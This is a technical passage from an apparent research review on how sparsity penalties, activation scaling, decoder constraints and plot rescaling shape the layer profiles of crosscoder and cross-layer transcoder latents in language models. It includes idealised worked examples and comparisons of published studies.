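If the cutoff in the batch is 1, BatchTopK keeps the wide latent and drops the narrow one, although the narrow one would reduce the error more. In general, a latent that spreads its norm evenly over $m$ layers scores $\sqrt{m}$ times as high as a single-layer latent that removes the same amount of error. This factor is 1.4 for two layers, 2.8 for eight and 4.2 for eighteen. The bias towards shared latents that Minder and colleagues tried to remove from their two-model crosscoder should therefore be stronger in a crosscoder with many layers.

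Concatenating the decoder vectors and taking the norm of the result would remove this advantage. The square of that score equals the squared error that the latent removes, at least when latents don't overlap. Nobody appears to have trained the same crosscoder with both scores to see how much the profiles differ.

The ranking affects which latents keep firing, but it doesn't lengthen any particular decoder vector. Single-layer latents that are seldom selected get few updates and may stop firing altogether. If they do, a plot of the remaining latents would overstate how many of the network's concepts span many layers.

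The limit on active latents also favours latents that span more layers, regardless of how latents are scored. As the earlier comparison showed, it discourages splitting a persistent concept by layer, but also encourages merging different concepts that often occur together. Splitting the first concept in the table into eight single-layer latents would leave each with a score of only 0.3.

### Decoder norms can come from other concepts

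Without a penalty, fitting the decoder is an ordinary regression. If a latent is either on or off and no other latents are active, its best decoder vector at a layer is the average activation there on tokens where the latent is on, minus the average where it is off. If other latents are active, the same applies to the part of the activation they leave unexplained. The decoder vector includes this whole difference, whether or not it comes from the latent's own concept.

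In an idealised example, a latent's concept is absent at layer 7, but on half of the tokens where the latent is active, a different concept adds a vector of length 0.4 to that layer, and no active latent represents it. If this other concept rarely occurs on other tokens, the average activation when the latent is active differs from the average when it is inactive by a vector of length 0.2, so the latent gets a decoder norm of 0.2 at layer 7.

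This norm is useful for reconstruction. It halves the average squared error at layer 7 on the latent's tokens, from 0.08 to 0.04. But it looks just like the norm of a concept that really is present with strength 0.2:

| At layer 7, when the latent is active | Norm under BatchTopK | Norm if an L1 penalty subtracts 0.25 | Error left under BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latent's own concept, strength 0.2 every time | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
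| Another concept, strength 0.4 half of the time | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The summed-norm penalty would have removed both, so dropping it brings back false layers along with the real weak ones. L1 doesn't reliably filter out false layers, because a more strongly associated concept can still produce a nonzero norm after the penalty. If the other concept has strength 1, the regression gives a norm of 0.5, which the penalty reduces to 0.25.

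The norm at layer 7 also depends on how common the other concept is on the remaining tokens. If the concept occurs on 30% of them, the decoder bias accounts for part of it, and the norm falls to 0.08. If it is equally common whether or not the latent is active, the norm is zero, because the decoder represents only concepts whose frequency differs between the two cases. Minder and colleagues allowed for such correlations in latent scaling, which is also a least-squares fit.

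A researcher could tell the two rows of the table apart by projecting layer 7's activation onto the latent's decoder direction at each token where the latent is active. Apart from noise, a weak but real concept gives values around 0.2, while the accompanying concept gives values near 0 on half of the tokens and near 0.4 on the other half.

A latent for the other concept would solve the problem if it were active on those tokens. The regression would then assign the 0.4 to that latent and leave the original one with a norm of zero at layer 7. But if the other concept exists only at layer 7, its latent scores just 0.4, and BatchTopK may not keep it. The two biases then reinforce each other, because the ranking excludes a narrow latent and a wider latent that often occurs with it picks up part of what the narrow one would have represented.

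How much of this happens in real crosscoders is unknown. Demou and colleagues trained crosscoders with BatchTopK and found nearly even decoder norms across layers, which both biases could help explain. However, they used eight neighbouring layers from the middle of each model, such as layers 8 to 15 of the 24 in Pythia-410M, and many concepts may really be present at all eight.

### How the other sparsity rules compare

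The other rules differ in whether they shrink a concept's weak layers, and in whether they reward a latent for being wide:

| Rule | Does it shrink weak layers? | Does it reward width? |
|---|---|---|
| L1 with summed norms | Yes, and the weakest fall to zero | No |
| L1 with the root-sum-square penalty | It shrinks all layers in proportion, so the profile keeps its shape | Yes |
| JumpReLU with a tanh penalty on the joint norm | As above, but hardly at all for strong latents | Yes, often almost as much as a count |
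| JumpReLU with an L0 penalty | No | Yes, as a count |
| TopK for each token | No | Yes, as a count |
| BatchTopK with summed norms | No | Yes, as a count, with an extra advantage in the ranking |
| TopK pooled across layers, with the joint norm | No | Yes, as a count |

Of the rules here, only L1 with summed norms favors neither wide nor narrow latents and removes weak layers while keeping the rest of the latent. A penalty that counted each pair of a latent and a layer might avoid both problems. It would still remove layers where the concept contributed less than the penalty for one pair, but it wouldn't shrink the others, and the total penalty for eight layers would be the same whether they belonged to one latent or were split among eight. No published crosscoder appears to use such a penalty.

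#### Penalties that level off

With JumpReLU, training still needs a penalty to control how many latents are active. One option is a function that rises steeply at first and then levels off. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used this penalty for the CLTs with which they traced computations in language models:

$$\lambda \sum_i \tanh\big(c \, f_i \, \lVert d_i \rVert\big)$$

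Here $\lVert d_i \rVert$ is the norm of the latent's concatenated decoder vectors, and $c$ controls how soon the penalty levels off. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for training CLTs, uses the same form.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* uses $c = 4$ in one of its training set-ups. At that value, the penalty's slope is more than 600 times smaller when $f_i \lVert d_i \rVert$ is 1 than when it is 0.1, so strong latents hardly shrink, while weak ones still do. Because the penalty uses the joint norm, it shrinks all of a latent's layers in the same proportion.

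Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, says that a tanh penalty comes closer to L0 than plain L1 does. In his experiments with small transcoders, plain L1 tended to produce duplicate features when there was spare capacity. Fewer duplicates should mean less splitting by layer, but the same property makes extra width nearly free. The following idealised figures compare the penalty for one latent that covers eight layers with the penalty for eight single-layer latents, again with $c = 4$, activation 1 and λ left out:

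| Strength at each layer | One wide latent, joint norm | One wide latent, summed norms | Eight single-layer latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 7.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 3.04 |

For a strong concept, the penalty is practically a count of latents, because the tanh has already levelled off and summing the norms inside it makes almost no difference. Even for the weak concept, the wide latent incurs only about a third of the penalty that narrow ones would. For the penalty not to favor wide or narrow latents, the tanh would have to be applied to each layer separately before summing.

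These CLTs aren't entirely free of shrinkage. *CLT-Forge* and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* both add a term to prevent dead latents. The term multiplies a latent's decoder norm by how far the latent is below its threshold, so it pushes the norm down on tokens where the latent is inactive. The coefficient is tiny (0.00003) in the second paper. The term also uses the joint norm, so it shouldn't remove individual layers.

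#### Counting active latents

An L0 penalty adds the same amount, λ, to the loss for every active latent, whatever its norms. Activating a latent therefore lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than λ. With λ at 0.64, a single-layer concept needs a strength above 0.8, while a concept spread evenly over eight layers needs only about 0.28 at each. This advantage for wide latents is smaller than the one BatchTopK gives with summed norms, because a wide latent must still reduce the total error by more than λ.

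Per-token TopK rewards width in a similar way, but every token must use the same number of latents. On a token with only a few concepts, a crosscoder would have to activate latents that hardly matter. On a complicated token, it would have to drop some useful latents, and it would tend to drop narrow ones first if it ranked them by summed norms. BatchTopK can use fewer latents on simple tokens and more on complicated ones, and Bussmann and colleagues found that SAEs consistently reconstructed activations better with it than with TopK. They didn't study crosscoders, so their results can't show whether this flexibility affects profiles.

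Pooled selection, as in *Cross-Layer TopK*, applies to CLTs, where each latent belongs to the layer it reads. It ranks the latents of all layers together by activation times the joint norm, which avoids the extra advantage that summed norms give to wide latents. An ordinary crosscoder doesn't need this pooling because its latents don't belong to particular layers.

### Evidence from cross-layer transcoders

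Most of the evidence on whether these rules make latents too wide comes from CLTs. But CLTs predict what each MLP adds to the residual stream, whereas a crosscoder usually reconstructs the stream itself. If a concept persists in the stream after layer 3, later MLPs don't need to write it again, so a CLT latent that writes to many later layers needs more explanation than a wide crosscoder latent.

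#### Skipped steps

In the hand-built network described earlier, a common sparsity penalty led a CLT to replace a two-step computation with a single step. The tanh figures above help explain why.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* also reports that CLTs and per-layer transcoders sometimes give very different accounts of the same behaviour in a real language model. In one example, Gemma 2 2B completes a well-known software licence that it has memorised. The CLT suggested a lookup from early layers to the answer. The per-layer transcoders showed later features for lists of present-tense verbs, which also activated on unrelated text. When the team altered these features, the model's predicted verb form changed, which suggests that the intermediate step is real and that the CLT missed it. But the team did not independently know the true circuit, and the two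 kinds of transcoder came from different projects, so the CLT's width may not be the only reason for the disagreement.

Sparsity can also produce a false mechanism even without extra layers. Olah trained transcoders on a network that computes the absolute value of each input. When he repeated one data point often enough, the transcoder learned a latent for that point, although the network didn't treat it specially. Whether it did so depended on the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty. Olah describes the results as very preliminary, but they suggest that limiting how many layers a latent can write to wouldn't prevent every error of this kind.

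The tanh figures may also explain why summing the decoder norms changed little in the informal Qwen 3 trial, though that trial may have used a different value of $c$. The trial is therefore weak evidence about summed norms under a plain L1 penalty, which, unlike tanh, doesn't level off. Summing also produced a wider range of decoder norms, which made $c$ harder to set.

#### Where the active latents read

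*Cross-Layer TopK* compares several rules for selecting latents on Qwen3-8B, a model with 36 layers. A separate TopK for each layer activates 10 latents at every layer, or 360 per token. Pooled selection also activates 360 per token, but most of layers 10 to 22 get between 12 and 14. The number peaks at 14.4 at layer 16 and is 0.9 at layer 36.

Much of this pattern reflects how hard the layers are to reconstruct. Across layers 5 to 27, the number of latents a layer gets under pooled selection has a correlation of 0.85 with its unexplained variance under the separate rule. The early layers are an exception. Layer 3 gets 13.8 latents even though it is easy to reconstruct. The paper attributes this to early latents being able to write to all later layers with little downside. A latent that reads layer 3 can write to 34 layers, compared with only one for a latent that reads layer 36.

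Pooled selection reconstructs 27 layers better than the separate rule does, and the last nine worse. Earlier latents contribute to the reconstruction at layer 36, and the crosscoder-like sharing of decoders hides where in the network that computation takes place, so the figure of 0.9 doesn't mean that little happens at that layer. A JumpReLU transcoder with an L0 penalty produced a similar pattern with larger differences between layers, from about 1.4 latents at one to 28.5 at another. It also had more active latents in total (452), and 41% of its dictionary was dead, so the comparison isn't even.

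Pooled selection also had the best replacement score, 0.617 compared with 0.577 for the separate rule. This score measures how much of the influence on the model's prediction passes through latents instead of unexplained error. It can't detect skipped steps, because a latent that skips a real computation can still reconstruct the outputs accurately.

#### Thresholds that are too high

The same paper tested a version of BatchTopK that pools across both layers and tokens. During training, it had 360 active latents per token and left 26.98% of the variance unexplained. With fixed thresholds on held-out text, it had 289 active latents per token and left 29.04% unexplained.

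The paper traces this to how the thresholds were estimated. Each latent's threshold was its smallest surviving activation per batch, averaged over the batches in which it fired. If the true cutoff is 1, a common latent will have some activation just above 1 in nearly every batch, so its estimate will be close to 1. A rare latent may fire only once in a batch, at 1.8, which makes 1.8 its smallest activation for that batch. Averaging values like this puts its estimate well above 1. Bussmann and colleagues describe a single threshold for all latents, which should be much less affected.

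Researchers set the threshold after training, so a high one leaves the decoder norms unchanged. It can still affect claims about width. If someone weights each latent's span by how often it activates, a high threshold will give rare latents too little weight. It can also skew any test that selects tokens on which a latent is active.

#### How much CLT latents write to later layers

The later shares above 0.8 that *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found in two public CLTs, measured on the squared decoder norm, need correcting for position, because early latents have more later layers to write to. A latent that spread its norm evenly over every layer available to it would have these shares:

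| CLT | Layer read (counting from 0) | Layers it can write to | Later share if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0 | 26 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18 | 8 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0 | 16 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 12 | 4 | 0.75 |

A share of 0.8 is therefore below the even level for a latent that reads layer 0, and slightly above it for one that reads layer 12 of the Llama model. A wide latent can also have the same share as one that mainly writes to a single distant layer. For example, a latent has a share of 0.8 if it writes equally to its own layer and four later ones, or if it writes to only one later layer with twice the norm it has at its own.

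The more closely a latent resembles an individual MLP neuron, the smaller its later share, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer and model. In late layers, neuron-like latents have a later share of around 0.5, well below the even level. In the paper's other experiments, on single-layer transcoders, neuron-like latents matched the MLP's computation better than other latents did and were more likely to reappear with a different random seed. The authors take these results as preliminary evidence that the connections to later layers don't reflect the original model's computation.

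Even a share of 0.5 is surprisingly high for such latents. An MLP neuron writes directly only to the output of its own layer, so a latent that copied it exactly would have a later share of zero. Perhaps later MLPs respond to what the neuron wrote, or the decoder has learned other things that they compute on the same tokens. Either way, about half of the latent's squared decoder norm goes to reconstructing the outputs of later layers.

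## How scaling activations and decoder weights changes a profile

Crosscoder researchers use "normalisation" for three operations. They may scale each layer's activations before training, constrain the lengths of the decoder vectors during training, or rescale finished profiles for easier comparison on a plot. Scaling the activations changes what a profile measures and, under an L1 penalty, which layers remain in it. Constraining the decoder can preserve or destroy a profile's shape. Rescaling for display preserves the shape but hides the latent's strength.

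### How the residual stream grows with depth

Scaling matters because later layers usually have larger activations. Heimersheim and Turner (2023) found in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* that the residual stream norm in GPT2-XL grew by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or almost fivefold in total. Most of the other models they checked also had long stretches of exponential growth, but in some of EleutherAI's models the norm fell. Dhor and Chen (2026) measured growth in *Intrinsic Structure* by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma 2 2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base across the layers they analysed.

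Growth probably has to do with how layers read the residual stream. In the models studied in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), each attention or MLP module reads a normalised copy of the stream and adds its output to the original. The length of an existing vector is hard to recover from the normalised copy, which makes the vector hard to cancel. Heimersheim and Turner favour the explanation that models overshadow old features by writing larger new ones. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple version of the arithmetic. If 16 layers each add an independent vector of length 1, the total has a length of about 4, so the next layer must write a vector about that long to have a comparable effect.

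The residual stream's norm grows much less in other designs. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) describes one that reduces the norm about 120-fold in one configuration. Features from earlier layers also don't always stay in the stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) cites evidence that several attention heads in a small model remove what a first-layer head wrote.

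### Absolute strength or share of the layer

As an idealised illustration, take four layers with typical norms of 1, 2, 4 and 8. One concept enters at layer 1 and stays in the stream unchanged. Another grows with the stream, so it keeps a constant share of each layer's activity. Both have strength 1 at layer 1, and one latent reconstructs each concept perfectly, with no sparsity penalty. The last column gives norm coherence, which is the sum of the latent's decoder norms divided by the largest:

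| Concept and units | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Norm coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, original units | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Unchanged, each layer divided by its norm | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 1.9 |
| Constant share, original units | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 1.9 |
| Constant share, each layer divided by its norm | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Normalising the layers makes the unchanged concept look like an early feature that fades. It also makes the growing concept look even across layers, although it peaks at layer 4 in the original units.

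The original units show how much of the concept's vector is in each layer, so they suit questions about whether a layer strengthened or weakened it. Normalised units show how prominent the concept is compared with everything else in the layer, which is closer to what later modules receive, since they read a normalised copy of the stream. Neither version measures whether the concept is present in a layer. At layer 4 the unchanged concept has only an eighth of its original share, but it could still be easy to detect if little else varies along its direction.

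Assuming that norms double at every layer exaggerates the effect. Suppose a concept stays unchanged across eight layers while the norm of the residual stream grows at a steady rate. If the stream's norm grows by a factor of 1.5 in total, as Dhor and Chen measured in Gemma, normalising lowers the concept's norm coherence from 8 to about 6.6. With the factor of 4.4 that they measured in Qwen3, the coherence falls to about 4.3.

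The 2024 profiles are in normalised units. If activation norms in that 18-layer model grew with depth, an unchanged concept would produce some of the gradual decay after a latent's peak. Growth can't explain the decay towards earlier layers, because normalising makes early layers look stronger. For latents that kept a high decoder norm through the last layers, the concepts would have had to grow along with the residual stream, unless the decoder was picking up other concepts. This fits the view of Lindsey and colleagues that residual connections don't simply carry these features forward.

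### How scaling interacts with the sparsity rule

An L1 penalty with summed norms subtracts the same amount from every layer's decoder norm, in whatever units the crosscoder trains on. If that amount is 0.15, the unchanged concept gets these norms:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on original activations | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Trained on normalised activations | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0 |
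| The normalised result, converted to original units | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Strength needed to survive normalised training, in original units | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Training on normalised activations removes layer 4 from the feature's profile, although the concept is as strong there as at layer 1. To stay in the profile at layer 4, a concept has to be eight times as strong there as at layer 1. The penalty therefore favours concepts that grow with the residual stream over concepts that later layers don't change.

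After scaling, researchers can convert results back to the original units. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026), which maps activations between models without a crosscoder, stores each layer's mean and standard deviation and reports its errors in those units. But conversion can't restore a layer that the penalty has removed, as the third row of the table shows.

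Training on the original activations causes a different problem. If the crosscoder makes the same percentage error at all four layers, layer 4 accounts for 75% of the total squared error and layer 1 for about 1%. A crosscoder with a limited dictionary would then mostly learn latents that reduce the error at layer 4. Lindsey and colleagues normalised each layer for this reason, and *Cross-Layer TopK* does the same to keep the errors of different layers comparable.

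BatchTopK doesn't shrink decoder norms, so for an isolated latent the conversion between units is exact. Scaling still affects which latents stay active. Suppose one concept exists only at layer 1 and another only at layer 4, each with half its layer's typical norm. In the original units their scores are 0.5 and 4, so the layer 4 concept ranks far higher, but after normalisation both score 0.5.

### Average activations and outlier tokens

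Researchers also have to decide how to define a layer's typical norm. The primer describes residual-stream activations as anisotropic, meaning that the activations of unrelated tokens tend to point in a similar direction. Much of a layer's norm may therefore come from an average vector that does little to distinguish tokens. The crosscoder's decoder bias can reconstruct this vector, so subtracting it beforehand changes the scale but makes little difference to what the latents have to represent.

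Suppose activations at two layers both vary around their average with a root-mean-square (RMS) length of 6, and a concept has strength 3 at each layer. The average vector is zero at the first layer but has length 8 at the second, which raises the second layer's overall RMS norm to 10. Dividing by that norm gives the concept a strength of 0.5 at the first layer and 0.3 at the second. Subtracting the average vector before dividing by the RMS norm, as Delisle and Tan do, gives 0.5 at both. The layer-map study subtracts only a single number per layer, the mean over all tokens and coordinates, so most of the average vector can remain.

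Outlier tokens can distort the scale much more. The first token of a sequence often has a very large norm. Suppose a text has 128 tokens, and at one layer the first has norm 100 and the others have norm 1. The median norm is 1, the mean is about 1.8, and the RMS norm is about 8.9. Dividing by the RMS norm would make every ordinary concept at that layer look almost nine times weaker than dividing by the median would. Heimersheim and Turner found that the norms of first tokens vary irregularly across layers, so the distortion would probably vary too and create the same false dip in many profiles.

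In this example, the first token also accounts for about 99% of the layer's total squared norm, so training would strongly favour using latents to reconstruct it. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* leaves out first tokens because they might destabilise training or waste capacity. *Cross-Layer TopK* drops every token whose norm exceeds 20 times the batch average at any layer, and almost all of these are first tokens. It applies this filter after normalising, so the outliers may still have affected the scales. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* scales by the median norm, which a few extreme tokens barely affect.

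Dropping tokens doesn't help with outlier dimensions, which are individual coordinates with unusually large values. According to the primer, these values get larger as models grow. If one coordinate accounts for most of a layer's norm, dividing by that norm mainly compares each concept with the outlier.

### Constraints on decoder norms

A decoder constraint is harmless if it only scales all of a latent's decoder vectors by the same factor, because the latent's activation can compensate and the profile keeps its shape.

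Fixing the joined decoder vector at length 1 is harmless in this sense, but it makes the norms of different latents hard to compare directly. In original units, the unchanged concept from the four-layer example would have a norm of 0.5 at each layer and an activation of 2, while a latent that writes to a single layer would have a norm of 1 there. A latent spread evenly over 18 layers would have a norm of only 0.24 at each, so an absolute cut-off of 0.3 would count it as absent everywhere.

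Forcing every layer's decoder vector to length 1 flattens every profile and makes reconstruction worse. If a concept has strengths 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 at four layers, the best shared activation is about 0.47, which leaves a third of the concept's squared strength unexplained. Training could reduce this error by adding latents or turning some decoder vectors away from the concept's direction, but a plot of norms wouldn't show either change.

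Constraining the decoder weights can also change the effect of the sparsity penalty. If the joined vector has length 1, a plain L1 penalty on activations equals the root-sum-square penalty, which can't remove individual layers. If the layer norms sum to 1, it equals the summed-norm penalty and can remove individual layers. "Unit-norm decoder" is therefore an incomplete description of a crosscoder trained with L1, because it doesn't specify which quantity is fixed at 1.

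The choice of units also affects which latents match across training runs. Delisle and Tan give decoder vectors unit length after scaling, and compare a shared scale for all outputs with a separate scale for each. They count latents from different runs as a match if their decoder vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.7 in the original units. This similarity mostly reflects the layers with the largest norms. For example, two latents with the constant-share profile might have the same direction at layer 4 but perpendicular directions at the other three layers. The cosine similarity of their joined vectors would be 0.75 in original units, enough for a match, but only 0.25 in normalised units.

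### Where the decoder starts

Training can be sensitive to the decoder's initial norms. The open-source replication reports that Neel Nanda, one of its contributors, found this for crosscoders trained across layers. The replication used an initial norm of 0.08 for its own two-model crosscoder and suggests tuning the value more carefully. Minder and colleagues, whose two crosscoders needed very different initial norms to converge, give the same advice.

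One plausible reason is that the encoder's gradients pass through the decoder. If the decoder vectors start out very short, changing a latent's activation hardly changes the reconstruction, so the encoder gets small gradients. If they start out very long, an L1 penalty is large at first and may switch off many latents before they learn anything. Both effects add up over layers, so an initial decoder norm that works well for two models may not suit 18 layers.

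Initial norms could also affect the profiles. Demou and colleagues draw the starting weights at random with the same variance at every layer. Random vectors drawn this way in about a thousand dimensions have almost equal lengths, so an untrained latent would already have a norm coherence of about 7.8 out of 8. After training, the average was above 7. These even profiles may be left over from initialization, but training could also produce them. A latent that rarely fires may keep much of its initial profile and so appear to span every layer.

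Minder and colleagues go further and start each latent with the same weights for both models, so every latent begins as shared. In a crosscoder trained across layers, the equivalent would be to start each latent with a flat profile and the same direction at every layer.

In *Cross-Layer TopK*, the starting weights give an advantage to latents that read early layers. Each latent's decoder vector starts with a norm of about 0.1 at every layer it can write to. A latent that reads layer 1 can write to all 36 layers, so its joined norm is about 0.58, six times that of a latent that reads layer 36. The ranking multiplies activation by this joined norm, so at equal activation the early latent starts with six times the score. Training may erase this difference, and the rule keeps ten times as many latents at first, which should reduce its effect. Still, it could partly explain why early layers end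 up with more active latents than their reconstruction difficulty would predict.

### Rescaling profiles for display

Lindsey and colleagues scaled each profile in their plot so that its peak was 1. This scaling doesn't change a profile's norm coherence, but it removes information about how much the latent matters and how reliable its smaller norms are.

Suppose one latent contributes (0.02, 0.03, 0.02) to three layers, and another contributes (2, 3, 2). After each is divided by its largest value, both appear on the plot as (0.67, 1, 0.67). If random variation in training changes each contribution by about 0.02, the weak latent's width could be entirely noise, while the strong latent's profile would hardly change. In the extreme case, a latent's decoder norms start equal across layers and barely change during training, so rescaling makes it appear to span every layer almost equally.

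Penalizing summed norms makes faint concepts appear to span fewer layers than they do. Rescaling also hides this distortion, because the plot doesn't show that a latent's peak was barely strong enough to survive the penalty.

Showing the original decoder norms alone wouldn't solve this, because a latent with a short decoder vector may have large activations. The product of decoder norm and activation is more informative than either one. For example, a latent with decoder norm 0.1 and a typical activation of 50 contributes 5, ten times as much as one with norm 1 and activation 0.5.

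Averaging rescaled profiles causes a related problem because it gives every latent equal weight. Suppose nine latents each contribute 0.1 to all four layers, and a tenth contributes 5 to layer 2 alone. The average rescaled profile is (0.9, 1, 0.9, 0.9), so nearly everything appears to be spread evenly. The actual contributions sum to (0.9, 5.9, 0.9, 0.9).

Dividing by the maximum also makes the whole profile depend on one layer. If a latent has norm 1 at all eight layers and an outlier raises its norm at one of them to 3, the other seven drop to 0.33 on the plot. Its norm coherence falls from 8 to about 3.3, even though nothing changed at those seven layers.

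### What crosscoder studies report

Published crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders differ widely in how they scale activations:

| Study | Scaling before training |
|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Each layer normalised separately |
| Demou and colleagues | None among the listed training settings |
| *Interactions between crosscoder features* | Squared errors at 17 points added without weights |
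| *Cross-Layer TopK* | MLP inputs and outputs at each layer scaled to the same average norm |
| Delisle and Tan | Mean subtracted, then division by RMS norm, with shared or separate output scales |
| *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* | Activations scaled by median norm to balance the two models |

The 17 points in *Interactions between crosscoder features* include both the residual stream and the normalised copies that modules read. A normalised copy in this model has a norm of about 28 (the square root of its 768 dimensions) at every depth, while the stream's norm can vary. Unless the activations were rescaled first, a latent's decoder norms could rise and fall from one point to the next just because the scale of the activations changes.

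The errors that Demou and colleagues report also suggest that the activations were not scaled. Dividing each crosscoder's mean squared error by its fraction of unexplained variance gives a variance of roughly 3.5 for Pythia-410M and 15 for Gemma 2 2B. These values would be similar if the activations had been put on a common scale. The paper describes the errors as being in native units, though they may have been converted back to those units after training.

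If so, Demou and colleagues' nearly even profiles and Lindsey and colleagues' more peaked ones from 2024 measure different things. A concept that stays in the stream unchanged would look even in Demou and colleagues' units but fade with depth in Lindsey and colleagues'. The difference in units probably explains only part of the contrast, since the two studies also used different sparsity rules, and one covered eight middle layers while the other covered a whole model.

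## Testing which layers a latent reads

Demou and colleagues found nearly even decoder norms, which show which layers their latents write to. To find out which layers the latents read, they blanked out one layer of the crosscoder's input at a time, and got much narrower spans. They concluded that standard crosscoders largely fail to find features that span several layers. The test shows that encoder and decoder spans can differ widely, but it doesn't establish this broader conclusion, because an encoder may need only one or two layers to detect a concept that is present in all eight.

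### Norm coherence and functional coherence

In symbols, the norm coherence of latent $i$ is

$$c_i^{\text{norm}} = \frac{\sum_{l} \lVert d_i^{\,l} \rVert}{\max_{l} \lVert d_i^{\,l} \rVert}$$

It is 1 if the latent writes to a single layer and $L$ if its norms are equal at all $L$ layers.

Functional coherence applies the same ratio to the encoder. Let $x$ be the activations of all layers for one token, and let $x^{(-l)}$ be the same activations with layer $l$ set to zero. The sensitivity of latent $i$ to layer $l$ is the average relative change in its activation:

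$$S_i^{\,l} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\,\left|\frac{f_i(x) - f_i(x^{(-l)})}{f_i(x) + \epsilon}\right|\,\right], \qquad c_i^{\text{func}} = \frac{\sum_{l} S_i^{\,l}}{\max_{l} S_i^{\,l}}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Suppose a latent's activation is 10, and it falls to 4 without layer 3, to 7 without layer 4 and to 9 without layer 5. Removing any other layer doesn't change it. The latent's sensitivities are then 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so its functional coherence is 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

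The ratio is the reciprocal of the largest layer's share of the total sensitivity. A value of 2 means that the largest layer accounts for half of the total. The other half could come from one more layer or from seven layers that contribute about 7% each, so a functional coherence of 2 doesn't necessarily mean that the latent reads two layers.

The test changes only the crosscoder's input. The language model runs as usual, so its later layers still contain whatever layer $l$ contributed to them. Functional coherence therefore can't show which layers the network used to compute a concept.

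### What the test found

Demou and colleagues trained their eight-layer crosscoders on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. BatchTopK kept an average of 64 of the 16,384 latents active per token. They measured functional coherence on 10 million held-out tokens.

On Pythia-410M, average norm coherence was above 7 out of a possible 8, while average functional coherence was about 2. Their ten example latents show how far apart the two measures can be:

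| What the latent responds to | Functional coherence | Norm coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs of advocacy, such as "lobbying" and "pleaded" | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| US states and cities | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| Supernatural beings and powers | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| Digits | 1.0 | 5.8 |
| Closing brackets | 1.0 | 5.5 |

The digit detector depends on one layer but writes to nearly all of them. Across the ten examples, norm coherence stays between 5.5 and 7.4, while functional coherence covers almost the whole possible range.

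The team picked these ten latents from the two extremes of functional coherence in its modified crosscoder for Gemma. They suggest that latents with high coherence represent meanings and those with low coherence represent surface patterns, but ten selected latents can't show how strong that relationship is.

The digit detector also shows that low functional coherence may not be a failure. Whether a token is a digit is a basic fact about the input, and it may well be detectable at all eight layers. If so, the latent represents a concept that spans the layers, its wide decoder profile is roughly right, and its encoder uses one of several layers that would work equally well.

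### Shared weights and masked layers

Demou and colleagues blame the narrow encoder spans on two properties of standard crosscoders. Each latent has a separate encoder vector for every layer, with nothing tying these vectors together, and the loss doesn't discourage a latent from relying on a single layer. Their alternative, the factorized masked crosscoder (fmxcoder), changes both properties.

#### Sharing weights across latents and layers

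The simpler of their two factorizations builds every encoder weight from three smaller tables:

$$E_{j,i,l} \approx \sum_{r=1}^{R} W_{jr}\, U_{ir}\, V_{lr}$$

Here $E_{j,i,l}$ is the weight that connects coordinate $j$ of layer $l$ to latent $i$. For each $r$, the table $W$ holds a direction in activation space, $V$ holds a pattern of strengths over layers, and $U$ determines how much each latent uses that pair. All latents share $W$ and $V$, so one training step can change many latents at several layers at once. The decoder has its own three tables. The paper's main results use a more flexible factorization called a tensor ring, which works on the same principle.

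For Pythia-410M, a standard crosscoder encoder has 8 × 1,024 × 16,384 weights, about 134 million. The team chose $R$ = 7,707, which gives the factorized encoder about the same number. The fmxcoder's advantages in the main comparison therefore don't come from a difference in size.

#### Hiding layers during training

The second change is layer masking. During training, the team set each layer's input to zero with probability $p$, independently for every layer and token, while the crosscoder still had to reconstruct all layers. With $p = 0.05$ and eight layers, about a third of tokens have at least one layer's input zeroed.

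An idealised illustration shows why this widens the encoder span. Suppose a concept has strength 1 at all eight layers, and a latent's decoder norms match it exactly. Layer $l$ contributes $w_l$ to the latent's activation, and these contributions add up to 1. Masking then causes an average squared error of

$$8\Big[\,p^2 + p(1-p)\sum_{l} w_l^2\,\Big]$$

on each token where the concept occurs. With $p$ at 0.05, the error is 0.40 if the latent reads one layer and about 0.07 if it reads all eight equally. Without masking it is zero in both cases. The eight layers carry identical information here, so the preference for reading all of them comes entirely from the masking.

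The team's experiments on Pythia-410M agree with this. As they raised $p$ from 0 to 0.1, the fmxcoder's average functional coherence rose from about 2 to about 4, although the language model didn't change. Functional coherence therefore depends partly on the $p$ chosen by whoever trained the crosscoder, so neither a high value nor a value of 2 can show by itself whether the network's features span many layers or few.

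Shrinking the fmxcoder had little effect on functional coherence. Without masking, it stayed between 1.5 and 2.1 as the team cut the number of weights to an eighth. The team kept the number of latents fixed, so this test doesn't show how functional coherence depends on dictionary size.

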